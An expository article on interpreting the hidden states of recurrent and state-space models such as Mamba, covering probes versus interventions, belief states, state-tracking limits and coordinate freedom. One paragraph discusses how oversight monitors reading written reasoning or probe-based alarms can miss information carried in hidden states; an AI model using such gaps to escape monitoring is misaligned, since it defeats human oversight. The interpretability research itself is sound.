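# Interpreting the hidden states of recurrent and state-space models

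## Hidden states and what would count as explaining one

A recurrent model processes a sequence one element at a time, whether the elements are words, sensor readings or daily prices. It carries a fixed-size set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next, and anything it can still use from earlier in the sequence has to fit into those numbers. "Hidden" means only that the state is neither input nor output, and anyone who runs the model can print it. But a model can predict its sequence accurately even when nobody can say what any of the numbers represents.

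In symbols, the state changes by a rule of the form

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)

where x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the state after that input, and f is a function that stays the same from step to step. A further function turns the state into an output y_t.

Unlike recurrent models, transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, have attention layers that store an entry for every earlier token (a word or piece of a word). They look back over these entries at each step, so the store grows with the text. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) describe the tradeoff between the two designs in terms of compression. Attention is effective but inefficient because it does not compress the context. Recurrent models are more efficient, but their effectiveness depends on how well they compress the context.

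### Update rules

The oldest family is the nonlinear recurrent neural network, or RNN. A standard version is

h_t = tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)

Here W and U are learned matrices, b is a learned vector, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. In *Uncovering the Functional Roles of Nonlinearity in Memory*, Brenner and Koppe (2025) describe the development from the simple networks of Elman and Jordan, which struggled to learn long-range dependencies, to later designs such as the LSTM, which added learned gates that protect what the state holds. Nonlinearity lets a network settle into any of several stable states, and lets the same input have different effects depending on the current state, but it also means there is usually no simple formula for h_t in terms of the inputs so far. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network whose internal weights are random and fixed, so training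 fits only the linear output layer.

A state-space model, or SSM, drops the squashing function:

h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t,  y_t = C h_t

The matrix A sets how the old state carries over, B how the input enters, and C how the state reaches the output. Starting from an empty state, one can now write out the whole history: h_t is B x_t, plus A B x_{t-1}, plus A² B x_{t-2}, and so on back to the start. Each past input makes its own contribution and the contributions simply add. (A full network stacks many such layers with nonlinear operations in between, so the network as a whole is not linear.)

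The weakness is that fixed A and B treat every input alike. Gu and Dao show this with a task called selective copying, in which a model must remember certain tokens scattered at random among filler. In an otherwise identical network, a layer with fixed coefficients reached 18.3% accuracy. When the coefficients depended on the input, accuracy rose to 97.0%. That change defines the selective SSM, of which Mamba is the best-known example:

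h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t-1} + Δ_t B_t x_t,  y_t = C_t h_t

A stays fixed after training, and its entries are negative, so exp(Δ_t A) multiplies the old state by a factor between 0 and 1. The model computes B_t, C_t and Δ_t from each token. B_t sets which components of the state receive the input, and C_t sets which components contribute to the output. Δ_t, the timestep gate, is a positive number that sets how strongly the token overwrites the state.

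The simplest case, a single state number with A = −1 and B = 1, shows why "gate" is the right word. Gu and Dao prove that the update becomes h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t x_t, where g_t = 1 − exp(−Δ_t) lies between 0 and 1. (The Δ_t B_t in the general formula approximates g_t when Δ_t is small.) The state keeps about 90% of its old value at Δ_t = 0.1 and about 5% at Δ_t = 3, and the current token supplies the rest.

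Gu and Dao call the input-dependence of Δ_t the main source of Mamba's improvement. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, studied the narrower question of which state components carry a layer's output, and ranked the coefficients differently. In Mamba the components of the state never mix, so a layer's output is an exact sum with one contribution per component. The components that carried the output changed with the text in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. At the most affected layers, a set of components picked for each passage gave roughly half the error of an equally large set picked in advance. When Bhattacharya froze each coefficient at its average value, freezing B_t removed most of this variation, while freezing Δ_t removed almost none. The two findings are compatible, since Δ_t can govern how long information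 lasts without determining which components hold it. But someone who interprets a Mamba state by watching Δ_t alone will miss where the information is stored.

The form of the update rule also limits what a state can track. One example is parity, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A single number can track parity by changing sign at every 1. Starting from 1, the inputs 1, 0, 1 give −1, −1, 1. In Mamba and its successor Mamba-2, the factor exp(Δ_t A) is always positive, so it can shrink the old state but never flip its sign. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a rotation to the update, and a half-turn flips the sign. The resulting model solves synthetic arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 does no better than guessing.

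### Where these models are in use

Transformers are still the industry standard, according to Lahoti and colleagues, but several of the large open language models of 2026 are hybrids, in which most of the sequence layers carry a fixed-size state and the rest use attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports 20 recurrent layers and 7 attention layers in Kimi Linear, 24 and 4 in the smallest Nemotron-H, and a three-to-one ratio in Qwen3.5. In August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters that its Qwen team describes as built on the foundation of Qwen3.5. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) presents two more hybrids, which NVIDIA designed for long-running agents.

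Memory is the main reason. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) contrasts attention's store, which grows as the model generates text, with the state of a Mamba-2 layer, which stays the same size. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), each Mamba layer has 256 heads, and each head holds a 64-by-128 block of numbers, for a total of about 2.1 million numbers per layer. An attention layer in the same model adds 512 numbers per token, so its store reaches that size after 4,096 tokens. The model accepts up to a million tokens.

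The attention layers remain because compression loses information. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) uses them to retrieve individual tokens directly, which a finite recurrent memory can hardly do exactly. The recurrent layers in the Qwen models are Gated DeltaNet layers. Their state is a matrix of associations between keys and values, with one gate that fades old content and another that controls writing. Examining only this matrix misses part of the state. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) points out that such a layer also carries a short window of recent input features, and that this window affects both what the layer writes and what it reads out.

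*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrid models, the recurrent layers build the query and the attention layers perform the lookup. An explanation of a hybrid's memory therefore has to cover both.

Models used outside language can be tiny. *BabyMamba-HAR* (2026) applies a selective SSM to recognising human activities on devices with very little computing power. A large Δ_t can mark a change of movement, and a small one can keep sensor noise out of the hidden state.

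### One number, four claims

Two million numbers per layer is a hard place to start. A model with one number already shows most of the trouble. Let

h_t = 0.5 h_{t-1} + x_t

with every input either 0 or 1 and the state starting at 0. The inputs 1, 0, 1 take the state to 1, then 0.5, then 1.25.

Written in binary, 1.25 is 1.01. Read from the left, those digits are the latest input, the one before it and the one before that. A decoder built for this code recovers the whole history from the single number 1.25, provided it also has the length of the sequence. (On a real computer the history eventually runs off the end. An ordinary 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so after a few dozen steps the oldest inputs are gone.)

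We now attach an output unit that gives 1 when h is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. If the latest input is 1, the state is at least 1. If the latest input is 0, the state is half of a number below 2, so it is less than 1. The output therefore always equals the latest input, and earlier inputs don't affect it.

Suppose that every recorded sequence happens to alternate, as in 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Someone studying the records notices that, from the third step on, the output matches the input from two steps earlier. They might make four different claims about what they have found, and each needs its own evidence.

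The weakest claim is that the model's behaviour tracks the regularity, which it does on all of these records. Establishing this requires only inputs and outputs, and it doesn't show what happens inside the model.

A claim about the model's internals would be that the input from two steps back is decodable from the state, meaning that some decoder can recover it. This is also true, and not only on alternating sequences, because the state's third binary digit is that input. In large models, the decoder is usually a linear probe, a linear map that researchers fit to recover a chosen quantity from a network's activations.

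It does not follow that the network uses that quantity. To find out, one has to intervene by editing the state during a run and watching the output. Subtracting 0.25 from 1.25 gives 1.0, the state the model would have reached had the first input been 0. The output stays at 1 and continues to match the latest input on later steps. Subtracting 1 instead, which removes the latest input, lowers the state to 0.25 and the output to 0. So the network uses the latest input but not the older one, even though the older one can be read from the state. In the parity model, by contrast, flipping the sign of the state once inverts every later answer.

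The size of the edit matters. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.25 would also have switched the output off, but no sequence of three inputs leads to 0.95, so that edit does not correspond to changing any past input and shows only that the output depends on h.

A similar gap between presence and use appears in real language models. To shrink the state of Mamba-2, *GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) scores each component by multiplying how strongly the inputs drive it by how strongly the layer's output picks it up, so a component that the inputs drive strongly can still score low. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the state dimension raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about one point from 13.17 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. This does not show that half the state is idle, because the scores are averages over sample text and concern each layer's immediate output.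 Bhattacharya's shifting components also give reason to expect that some of what looks dispensable on one kind of text is used on another.

### What a checkable account contains

The remaining claim is that somebody can explain what the state is doing, in a form that others can test. A checkable account has to state a mapping from states to variables, and an update rule for those variables, and together these have to yield predictions about interventions and new inputs that could turn out false. The variables can be a count, a running score, or the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden causes of the sequence (a belief state). If φ is the mapping, f the model's own update and u the proposed rule, the core requirement is

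φ(f(h, x)) = u(φ(h), x)

Running the model for a step and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then applying the rule. The account must also specify the range of states and inputs for which this is supposed to hold.

In such an account of the one-number model, the mapping sets the variable to 1 if h is at least 1 and to 0 otherwise. The rule sets the variable to the new input, whatever its previous value. The output equals the variable. The scope is inputs of 0 or 1 and states from 0 up to, but not including, 2. A single sequence of 0s and 1s on which the output differed from the latest input would refute the account. So would an edit to h that changed the output while keeping h within scope and without changing whether h is at least 1.

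The account is false if it is not limited to sequences of 0s and 1s. If the model receives 0.6 three times, its state runs 0.6, 0.9, 1.05, and the output switches from 0 to 1 at the third step although the input has not changed. A rival account, in which the model keeps a fading total and compares it with a threshold, predicts the switch correctly. Both accounts predict the same outputs on every sequence of 0s and 1s, so no amount of such data could distinguish them.

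Anyone who proposes an explanation of a hidden state has to specify how the state maps to what it supposedly represents before testing the explanation. "The state encodes the context" does not qualify as an explanation, because no result would count against it.

The hidden states of small trained networks can sometimes be almost fully explained. Brenner and Koppe trained a nearly linear RNN to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Its state moved almost entirely along one line, which accounted for 98% of the variance. The state decayed very slowly along that line, and words such as "terrible" produced the large jumps. This gives us a mapping (position on the line is the sentiment so far) and a rule (hold the score, and shift it at words that carry sentiment). If the explanation is right, pushing the state far enough along the line in mid-review should reverse the verdict,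 and pushing it sideways should not. The 98% figure is no substitute for testing this, because a direction with little variance may still affect the output.

Explaining hidden states matters for the oversight of AI systems because much of that oversight consists of a person or a second model reading the reasoning that a language model writes down and looking for signs of trouble. An activity classifier on a wristband writes no reasoning to read, and a hybrid language model may write a lot while its hidden states also carry information from token to token that appears in no transcript. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls SSMs "a more opaque architecture", partly because they lack the explicit neuron representations on which much interpretability research on Transformers relies. An overseer can still train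 a decoder on the states and raise an alarm when it detects something unwelcome. But if the network does not use the decoded quantity, the alarm relies on a correlation in past data. In the one-number model, a monitor that treated the output as the input from two steps back would be right on every alternating sequence but could be wrong on any other.

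## What accurate prediction requires a hidden state to contain

The state of the one-number model held a whole history of inputs, although the output used only the latest. So a state can contain far more than good prediction needs. A short argument is enough to establish the minimum that a perfect predictor's state must contain.

### Histories that must stay apart

If a recurrent model's next-symbol probabilities are exactly right after every history that can occur, then two histories that imply different probabilities for some continuation must lead to different hidden states. When two histories lead to the same state and the same symbols follow, the model passes through the same states and gives the same probabilities at each step. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of those step-by-step probabilities, so the two histories must imply the same probability for every continuation.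 Histories that imply the same probabilities for all continuations may share a state, but they don't have to.

To predict accurately, a hidden state must distinguish histories that lead to different futures, even if they give the same probabilities for the next symbol. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who knows this pattern, but not where in it the sequence started, can be sure after seeing 01 that the random bit comes next. After seeing 10, the observer can't tell whether the 1 or the 0 was the random bit. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either history, but the symbol after that is certain to be 0 following 01 and has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 following 10. A model that gave both histories the same hidden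 state could still predict the next symbol as well as possible, but would predict the one after it less accurately. It could safely give 001 and 101 the same state, since both end just before the random bit.

A summary that keeps everything in the history that bears on the future is a sufficient statistic. Formally, a summary b of the history is sufficient if

P(future | b) = P(future | history)

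The complete history is trivially a sufficient statistic for predicting the future, and so is the binary code in the one-number model. The minimal sufficient statistic merges all histories that give the same distribution over futures.

"State" has to mean everything passed from one step to the next across all layers, including the short window of recent inputs that some recurrent layers keep. Shai and colleagues trace the result for recurrent networks to 2001 work by Shalizi and Crutchfield. They add that the implication is much less obvious for transformers, which don't have to compress the past into a single state.

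### Beliefs about hidden causes

A hidden Markov model moves at random among unobserved internal states and emits a symbol at each move. Its next move depends only on its current state. These states belong to the source of the data, not to the network, so calling them causes avoids confusion with the network's hidden states. For each symbol x, the entry in row i and column j of a matrix T^(x) is the probability that a process in cause i moves to cause j and emits x.

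An observer who knows these matrices but sees only the symbols can keep a row of probabilities η, one for each cause. That row is the belief state. When the symbol x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

η' = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the probability the observer had given to x. The belief state is a sufficient statistic, because the probability of every future follows from it. (Some authors use the name more widely. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), any sufficient statistic of the history counts as a belief state.)

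The standard test case is Mess3, a process with three causes and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step, it stays in the same cause with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting cause's own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

An observer with no information assigns each of the three causes a probability of one third. Allowing for a possible move leaves these probabilities unchanged. Seeing an A multiplies them by 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, and normalizing gives a belief of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Before the next observation, allowing for another possible move changes the belief to (0.7725, 0.1138, 0.1138). If that observation is a B, multiplying by 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075 gives (0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085), and dividing by the sum, 0.1632, gives about (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

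If B comes before A, the first two numbers swap. The chance that the next symbol is A is 0.348 after AB and 0.504 after BA. A hidden state that only counted symbols would not predict optimally, because AB and BA have the same counts.

The mixed-state presentation of a process is a diagram with a node for every belief the observer can reach and an arrow for every symbol that leads from one belief to another. It describes what a predictor has to do, and it can be much larger than the process itself. Another process in the same study has 5 causes and 36 beliefs, and Mess3 has 3 causes and infinitely many beliefs. A run of As shows why Mess3 has infinitely many. Successive As raise the probability of the first cause to 0.850, 0.975, 0.988 and 0.989, approaching a limit near 0.9893 without ever reaching it.

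These beliefs form a fractal. Three probabilities that sum to 1 fix a point in a triangle, with certainty about one cause at each corner. After an A, the first cause has a probability of at least 0.374, even if the observer had been certain of a different cause. The same goes for the other two symbols and their causes. So once a symbol has arrived, the belief can't lie in the middle of the triangle, where all three probabilities are below 0.374. Each further symbol maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself near one corner, and the hole goes with it. Repeating this gives holes within copies within copies. (The copies overlap, so some of the smaller holes fill in.)

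### Belief states in trained networks

Shai and colleagues were the first to find this geometry in transformers. They trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 sequences, with no information about the causes. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which had 64 numbers in this model. A linear map fitted from the final residual stream to the exact beliefs reproduced the fractal, and it still worked on the 80% of inputs they had left out of the fit. A fit from 64 numbers to a flat picture might produce the shape by chance, so they also shuffled which belief went with which input. The fitted points then collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

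The process with 36 beliefs tested whether the transformer keeps distinctions that it will need only for later predictions, because many of the 36 beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the transformer matched the true distances well (R² = 0.95) but matched differences in next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31), so the transformer had kept those distinctions. The experiment did not test whether the transformer computes its predictions from these beliefs.

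The argument applies directly to recurrent networks, and Shai and colleagues cite a June 2024 replication in them by Keenan Pepper. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) then trained transformers, plain RNNs and two gated kinds of RNN, the LSTM and the GRU, on three processes. One was Mess3. No hidden Markov model with a finite number of causes can generate the other two, Bloch Walk and the Moon process. A single quantum bit can generate Bloch Walk, and the observer's belief is then a point in a disc. No finite quantum system can generate the Moon process, but vectors of three numbers with linear update rules can.

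"Quantum" here describes the most compact mathematics for predicting the sequence, and neither the networks nor the data were physically quantum. In all three cases, a linear map plus a constant recovered the compact beliefs from the LSTM's activations, and the angles between pairs of beliefs matched theory with an R² of 0.99 or more. Beliefs from a classical approximation based on the last three symbols matched far worse on the two exotic processes, with an R² of 0.56 or less. This rules out only one classical rival. Still, searching a hidden state for the probabilities of causes may fail, because the numbers required for prediction need not be probabilities.

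The strict argument assumes exact predictions, so it doesn't apply to any of these networks. In Mess3, the chance of another A is 0.7646 after three As at the start of a sequence and 0.7654 after four. Telling those rates apart by counting outcomes would take about two million examples of each history. A network that merged the two histories would predict almost as well. Histories missing from the training data don't affect the training loss, so training doesn't directly push the network to preserve a distinction that would matter only if the source changed its behaviour.

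For real networks, then, the evidence is empirical. Shai and colleagues found that the fitted beliefs became more accurate as the training loss approached its optimum, but their processes had at most five causes and three symbols. For natural language, they expect belief states to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network would have to compress them, and they leave open what it would discard. Even in the small cases, accurate prediction requires only that the information be present, not that it be encoded linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the 36-belief process without a linear code.

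### What an update rule can track

Neither study trained an SSM, although Shai and colleagues expected to find the same geometry in Mamba. Mamba's diagonal transition matrices are a possible obstacle. The numerator of the update formula, η T^(x), is linear in η, so a linear recurrence with T^(x) as its transition matrix would carry the belief exactly, up to a scale factor. But diagonal matrices give the same product in any order. The Mess3 matrices don't, since the sequences AB and BA lead to different beliefs. A Mamba layer therefore can't carry the belief with this recurrence, though several layers together might approximate it.

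Most research on such limits concerns state tracking, where each input is an update and the model must report the combined result so far. The observer is never uncertain, so the belief state is just the current situation. Parity is the simplest case, and tracking five objects through repeated rearrangements is a harder one.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that Mamba and the earlier SSM S4 can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits for these problems have fixed depth and moderate size, and their gates check whether at least k of their inputs are 1. The result holds because the recurrence unrolls into sums and products. With diagonal matrices, the long products involve only single numbers, and a shallow circuit can compute those in parallel. Tracking five objects as they are rearranged is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a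 class whose circuits may grow deeper as the input grows. A one-layer nonlinear RNN can solve this problem at every length, but if the two classes differ, neither Mamba nor S4 can do so with a fixed number of layers.

The classes are widely conjectured to differ, but nobody had proved this by August 2026. The November 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, concern the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix, so they do not settle the conjecture.

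In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer. This also happened on a problem that TC⁰ circuits are known to solve, so complexity classes can't explain why the models needed more layers there. Either these models can express only part of TC⁰, or training doesn't find the solution.

The limit on parity needs no conjecture. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, considered an input of nothing but 1s. In a diagonal model, each further 1 multiplies a component of the state by the same factor and adds the same amount. If the factor is zero or positive, the component moves steadily in one direction, and with finite precision it eventually stops changing, while parity goes on alternating. They proved that at least one layer needs a transition matrix with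 an eigenvalue that is not a real number of zero or more. (The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are the entries on its diagonal.)

Widening the range of Mamba's eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], without adding computation, raised its parity score from 0 to 1 on sequences up to about six times as long as those in training, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sign change must also depend on the input, as the title of *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) says, because a state that flips at every step counts steps regardless of which of them were 1s.

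Counting modulo 3 requires a state that can rotate, and therefore complex eigenvalues. Real eigenvalues can flip the state's sign, but the state then ends up alternating between at most two values, too few to distinguish three remainders. Mamba-3 has a complex-valued state, and Lahoti and colleagues let its rotation angle depend on the token. If each 1 rotates the state by a third of a turn, three 1s return it to where it started. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) reports that Mamba-3 scored 100% on parity and 95% on counting modulo 3. The model scored below 5% on both when the rotation was removed or fixed at the same angle for every token.

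### Passing at the training length

A model that can represent the right rule may still fail to hold on to the result. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, give a proof that is easy to follow for parity. Let c₀ and c₁ be the hidden states for even and odd. Two 1s in a row should return each of them to itself. In an SSM, the two updates together amount to F(h) = Ah + b for some matrix A and vector b. Subtracting F(c₀) = c₀ from F(c₁) = c₁ gives

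A(c₁ − c₀) = c₁ − c₀

So A preserves the direction that separates the two states, along with any error in that direction. Small errors can build up until the model confuses even with odd.

A nonlinear update can pull the state back after a disturbance. Suppose the update replaces the state h with −tanh(3h) when the input is 1 and with tanh(3h) when the input is 0. The state then settles near plus or minus 0.995. If a disturbance moves it to 0.8, the next two updates raise its magnitude to 0.984 and then 0.995.

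Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 steps and tested them on up to 1,000. The table gives the longest sequences on which two-layer versions were at least 90% accurate, for the best of several training runs.

| Model | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Rearranging three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 60 | failed in training |
| Mamba-3 | 300 | 100 | 60 |
| Mamba with negative eigenvalues | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
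| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| RNN with input-dependent gate | 700 | 400 | 1,000 |
| RNN with tanh | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

For a given input, every model except the last has an update of the form Ah + b. The long runs in the parity column are consistent with the proof because, with a sign flip, an error changes sign at every 1 and can stay small enough for the answer to remain readable. The gated RNN lasted 1,000 steps on three objects, so a model without error correction can still last a long time. On that task, the researchers measured how far states with the same correct answer had spread, relative to the gap between states with different answers. The step at which the spread first reached half the gap had a correlation of 0.87, on logarithmic scales, with how long a model lasted.

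In the table, Mamba passes the parity test at length 60, even though the eigenvalue proof shows it can't solve parity at every length. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) reports a similar pattern on parity and counting modulo 3. With one random seed, Mamba models trained at length 16 were at least 99.9% accurate at that length on both tasks. At length 64, their accuracy was 69.6% on one task and 57.1% on the other, while plain RNNs stayed at 100%.

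A shortcut can produce this pattern. A linear state can keep a running total of the 1s, and the nonlinear operations after it can learn to answer "odd" for 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15. Training sequences of length 16 never contain seventeen 1s, so the model gets no examples of the right answer for that total. For rearranged objects, depth offers another shortcut. If one layer combines neighbouring updates in pairs and the next combines the pairs, each extra layer doubles the length that the model can handle. That would fit the growing depth that Merrill and colleagues observed, though neither their work nor the length-16 tests established which shortcut the models had learned.

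A running total is enough to predict parity perfectly at every length the model was trained on. It separates odd histories from even ones, but it also separates 3 from 5, which the task doesn't require. At length 16, the accuracy of a linear decoder with enough capacity would not show whether the state stores parity or a total. Editing the state could show this. Adding 2 to a total of 4 should leave the answer unchanged, but adding 2 to a total of 16 produces a number the model has never seen. A state that stored only parity would not have this limit.

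## Why the same behaviour allows many internal descriptions

A stored total and a stored parity are different variables, and a long enough sequence can reveal which one a model stores. Other differences between hidden states never affect the output, however long the sequence. This is easiest to see in linear models.

### Two memories, or one unit with a partner

Take a linear state-space model, h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t with output y_t = C h_t, and describe its state by g_t = M h_t instead, where M is any invertible matrix. Substituting h = M⁻¹g gives

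g_t = MAM⁻¹ g_{t-1} + MB x_t,  y_t = CM⁻¹ g_t

Replacing the state h with Mh, where M is an invertible matrix, changes (A, B, C) to (MAM⁻¹, MB, CM⁻¹). Engineers call this a similarity transformation. A single input of 1 followed by zeros produces the outputs CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. Because the model is linear, these numbers determine its output on every sequence when it starts from a zero state. In the new coordinates, CAᵏB becomes (CM⁻¹)(MAM⁻¹)ᵏ(MB). Every M⁻¹ cancels with the M next to it, which leaves CAᵏB.

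For example, let A = diag(0.9, 0.5), B = (1, 1) and C = (1, 1). The state then consists of two independent memories, and each input enters both. The slow memory keeps 90% of its value at each step, the fast one keeps 50%, and the output is their sum. A single input of 1 produces the outputs 2, 1.4, 1.06 and 0.854 in the first four steps.

Now choose M = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], so that the new state holds the sum of the two memories and their difference. The matrices become

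A = [[0.7, 0.2], [0.2, 0.7]],  B = (2, 0),  C = (1, 0)

This looks like a different system. The input enters one unit, and the output is read from that same unit. A second unit has no direct connection to the input or output, but each unit receives a fifth of the other's value at every step. After a single input, the state goes through (2, 0), (1.4, 0.4), (1.06, 0.56) and (0.854, 0.604), and the outputs are the same as before.

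A researcher who found one of these descriptions in one trained model and the other in a second model might report two mechanisms, and input-output data could not show whether the report was right. Behaviour does determine the rates of forgetting in this example, because both versions of A have the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5.

Deleting a component doesn't settle the matter either. Without the fast memory, the outputs are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. With the partner held at zero, they are 2, 1.4 and 0.98. These are different edits to the same state, since zeroing the partner amounts to replacing both memories with their average. "The network uses component 2" is therefore a claim about a choice of coordinates until someone says which direction in the state they edited and what they held fixed. (Even then, several circuits can pass the same test.)

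### Parts of a state that behaviour cannot show

Models with the same behaviour can differ by more than a change of coordinates. A direction in the state is reachable if inputs can move the state along it, starting from zero, and the vectors B, AB, A²B and so on span all the reachable directions. A direction v is unobservable if a change along it never affects any output, which is the case when Cv, CAv, CA²v and so on are all zero.

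The silent partner passes both tests. B = (2, 0) and AB = (1.4, 0.4) point in different directions, so inputs can move the state anywhere in the plane. For the partner's direction v = (0, 1), Cv is 0 but CAv is 0.2, so a change in the partner affects the output one step later.

If we change C to (1, 0) in the two-memory example, the fast memory becomes unobservable. It still follows the inputs, and a decoder could still read it, but no output depends on it. If we change B to (1, 0) instead, the fast memory becomes unreachable and stays at zero. In both cases, we could delete it or add any number of others like it without changing any output. A linear model with no unreachable or unobservable directions is called minimal. By a standard theorem of control theory, two minimal models with the same behaviour differ only by a change of coordinates.

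Trained networks seldom have hidden-state directions with exactly no effect on their behaviour, but they have many with little effect. Balanced truncation, a classical method for shrinking linear systems, removes directions that inputs barely change and that barely affect outputs. The GHOST scores of Menezes and Kyrillidis apply the same idea to Mamba-2 by multiplying the squared size of each state component by the squared entry of C that weights it in the output.

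Because the choice of coordinates is free, doubling a component and halving its entry in the readout matrix C doesn't change the output. Neither number means much alone, but their product stays the same, so it makes sense to rank components by the product. When Menezes and Kyrillidis removed 90% of the components from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, perplexity rose from 13.17 to 2,158 if they ranked components by size alone, to 33.1 if they ranked by the readout alone, and to 25.1 if they ranked by the product.

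Weight size was a poor guide to which components matter. Across the model's 6,144 state components, the size of the weights that write and read a component had no positive correlation with its GHOST score. Removing the half with the smallest weights gave a perplexity of 29.3, worse than the 17.8 from removing half at random.

GHOST uses only the immediate output, so it would give the silent partner a score of zero. But Mamba-2 has no silent partners, because its state components never mix.

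Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMAMBA*, use reachability and observability to measure which image patches influence a vision SSM. They first measured each patch's effect on the final state. The resulting heatmaps were brightest in the corners, where the model's scans of the image begin and end, because stable transition matrices shrink the effect of earlier inputs. The classifier averages the outputs from all patches, so they instead summed each patch's effect on all those outputs. Each effect has the form C(A…A)B, so changing the state coordinates does not alter it.

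For diagonal models, they also give a shortcut that scores each component as B²C²/(1 − a²), where a is the fraction of its value that the component keeps at each step. In our example, the slow memory scores 5.3 and the fast one scores 1.3.

Mabrok and Zafari call their approach "faithful by construction", which is too strong because the formulas hold the coefficients fixed, whereas changing a patch in a selective SSM also changes the coefficients. Later layers also may not use an earlier layer's output. Their evidence is heatmaps for mammograms, skin lesions and blood cells, in which influence is concentrated in fewer patches in deeper layers. They did not test whether deleting high-scoring patches changes the diagnosis more than deleting low-scoring ones.

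### How far the architecture fixes the coordinates

Real architectures don't allow every M. Mamba's transition matrix is diagonal, and its entries generally differ. Such a matrix stays diagonal only if M just reorders or rescales the components, so a Mamba layer can hold the two independent memories but not the coupled pair.

In Mamba-2, a single number sets the decay of every component in a head, so the transition matrix alone constrains the coordinates less than it would if the components had different decays. If A is a number a times the identity matrix, then MAM⁻¹ = A for every invertible M, and a change of coordinates alters only B_t and C_t.

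Mamba-2 narrows the choice of M because the layer computes B_t and C_t from the token and then applies a nonlinear function, SiLU, to each of their entries. Mixing entries after SiLU generally gives a different result from mixing them before it, so most choices of M would require coefficients that a Mamba-2 layer can't produce. Reordering the components still works, provided that heads sharing B_t and C_t are reordered together.

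In a plain tanh RNN, one can also reorder the units or flip their signs and adjust the weights to keep the same behaviour, because tanh acts on each unit separately and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For 128 units, this gives more than 10²⁵⁰ settings of the weights with identical behaviour, though the differences between them are trivial.

These limits concern which networks of a given type can produce the same behaviour, but they don't establish that single components are the right variables for an explanation. Shai and colleagues, for instance, recovered belief states using a linear map over all the activations.

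### What survives a change of coordinates

In a nonlinear network, any invertible function φ can replace M. If the original update is f, the relabelled update is φ∘f∘φ⁻¹, which maps the relabelled state back to the original, applies f, and maps the result forward again. Two systems related in this way are conjugate if φ and its inverse are continuous. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) defines "same computation" as conjugacy. Conjugacy imposes the same condition as a checkable account, φ(f(h, x)) = u(φ(h), x), but also requires that φ discard no information.

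The usual way to describe mechanisms despite the freedom to relabel is to look for properties that no smooth relabelling can change. One is the number of fixed points, which are states that the update maps to themselves while the input stays constant. If f(h*) = h*, the relabelled update maps φ(h*) to itself, so the fixed points match one to one.

Relabelling the hidden states with a smooth, invertible map φ also preserves the stability of fixed points. The Jacobian J at a fixed point is the matrix of derivatives that describes how small displacements grow or shrink in one step. Relabelling turns J into DJD⁻¹, where D holds the derivatives of φ at the fixed point. This is a similarity transformation, so it preserves the eigenvalues. Relabelling can change distances, angles and the share of variance along a direction.

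A relabelling whose inverse is not smooth can change the eigenvalue at a fixed point. For example, φ(h) = h³ is continuous and invertible, but its inverse has infinite slope at zero. It turns the update h → 0.5h into h → 0.125h, so the fixed point at zero stays stable but its eigenvalue changes from 0.5 to 0.125.

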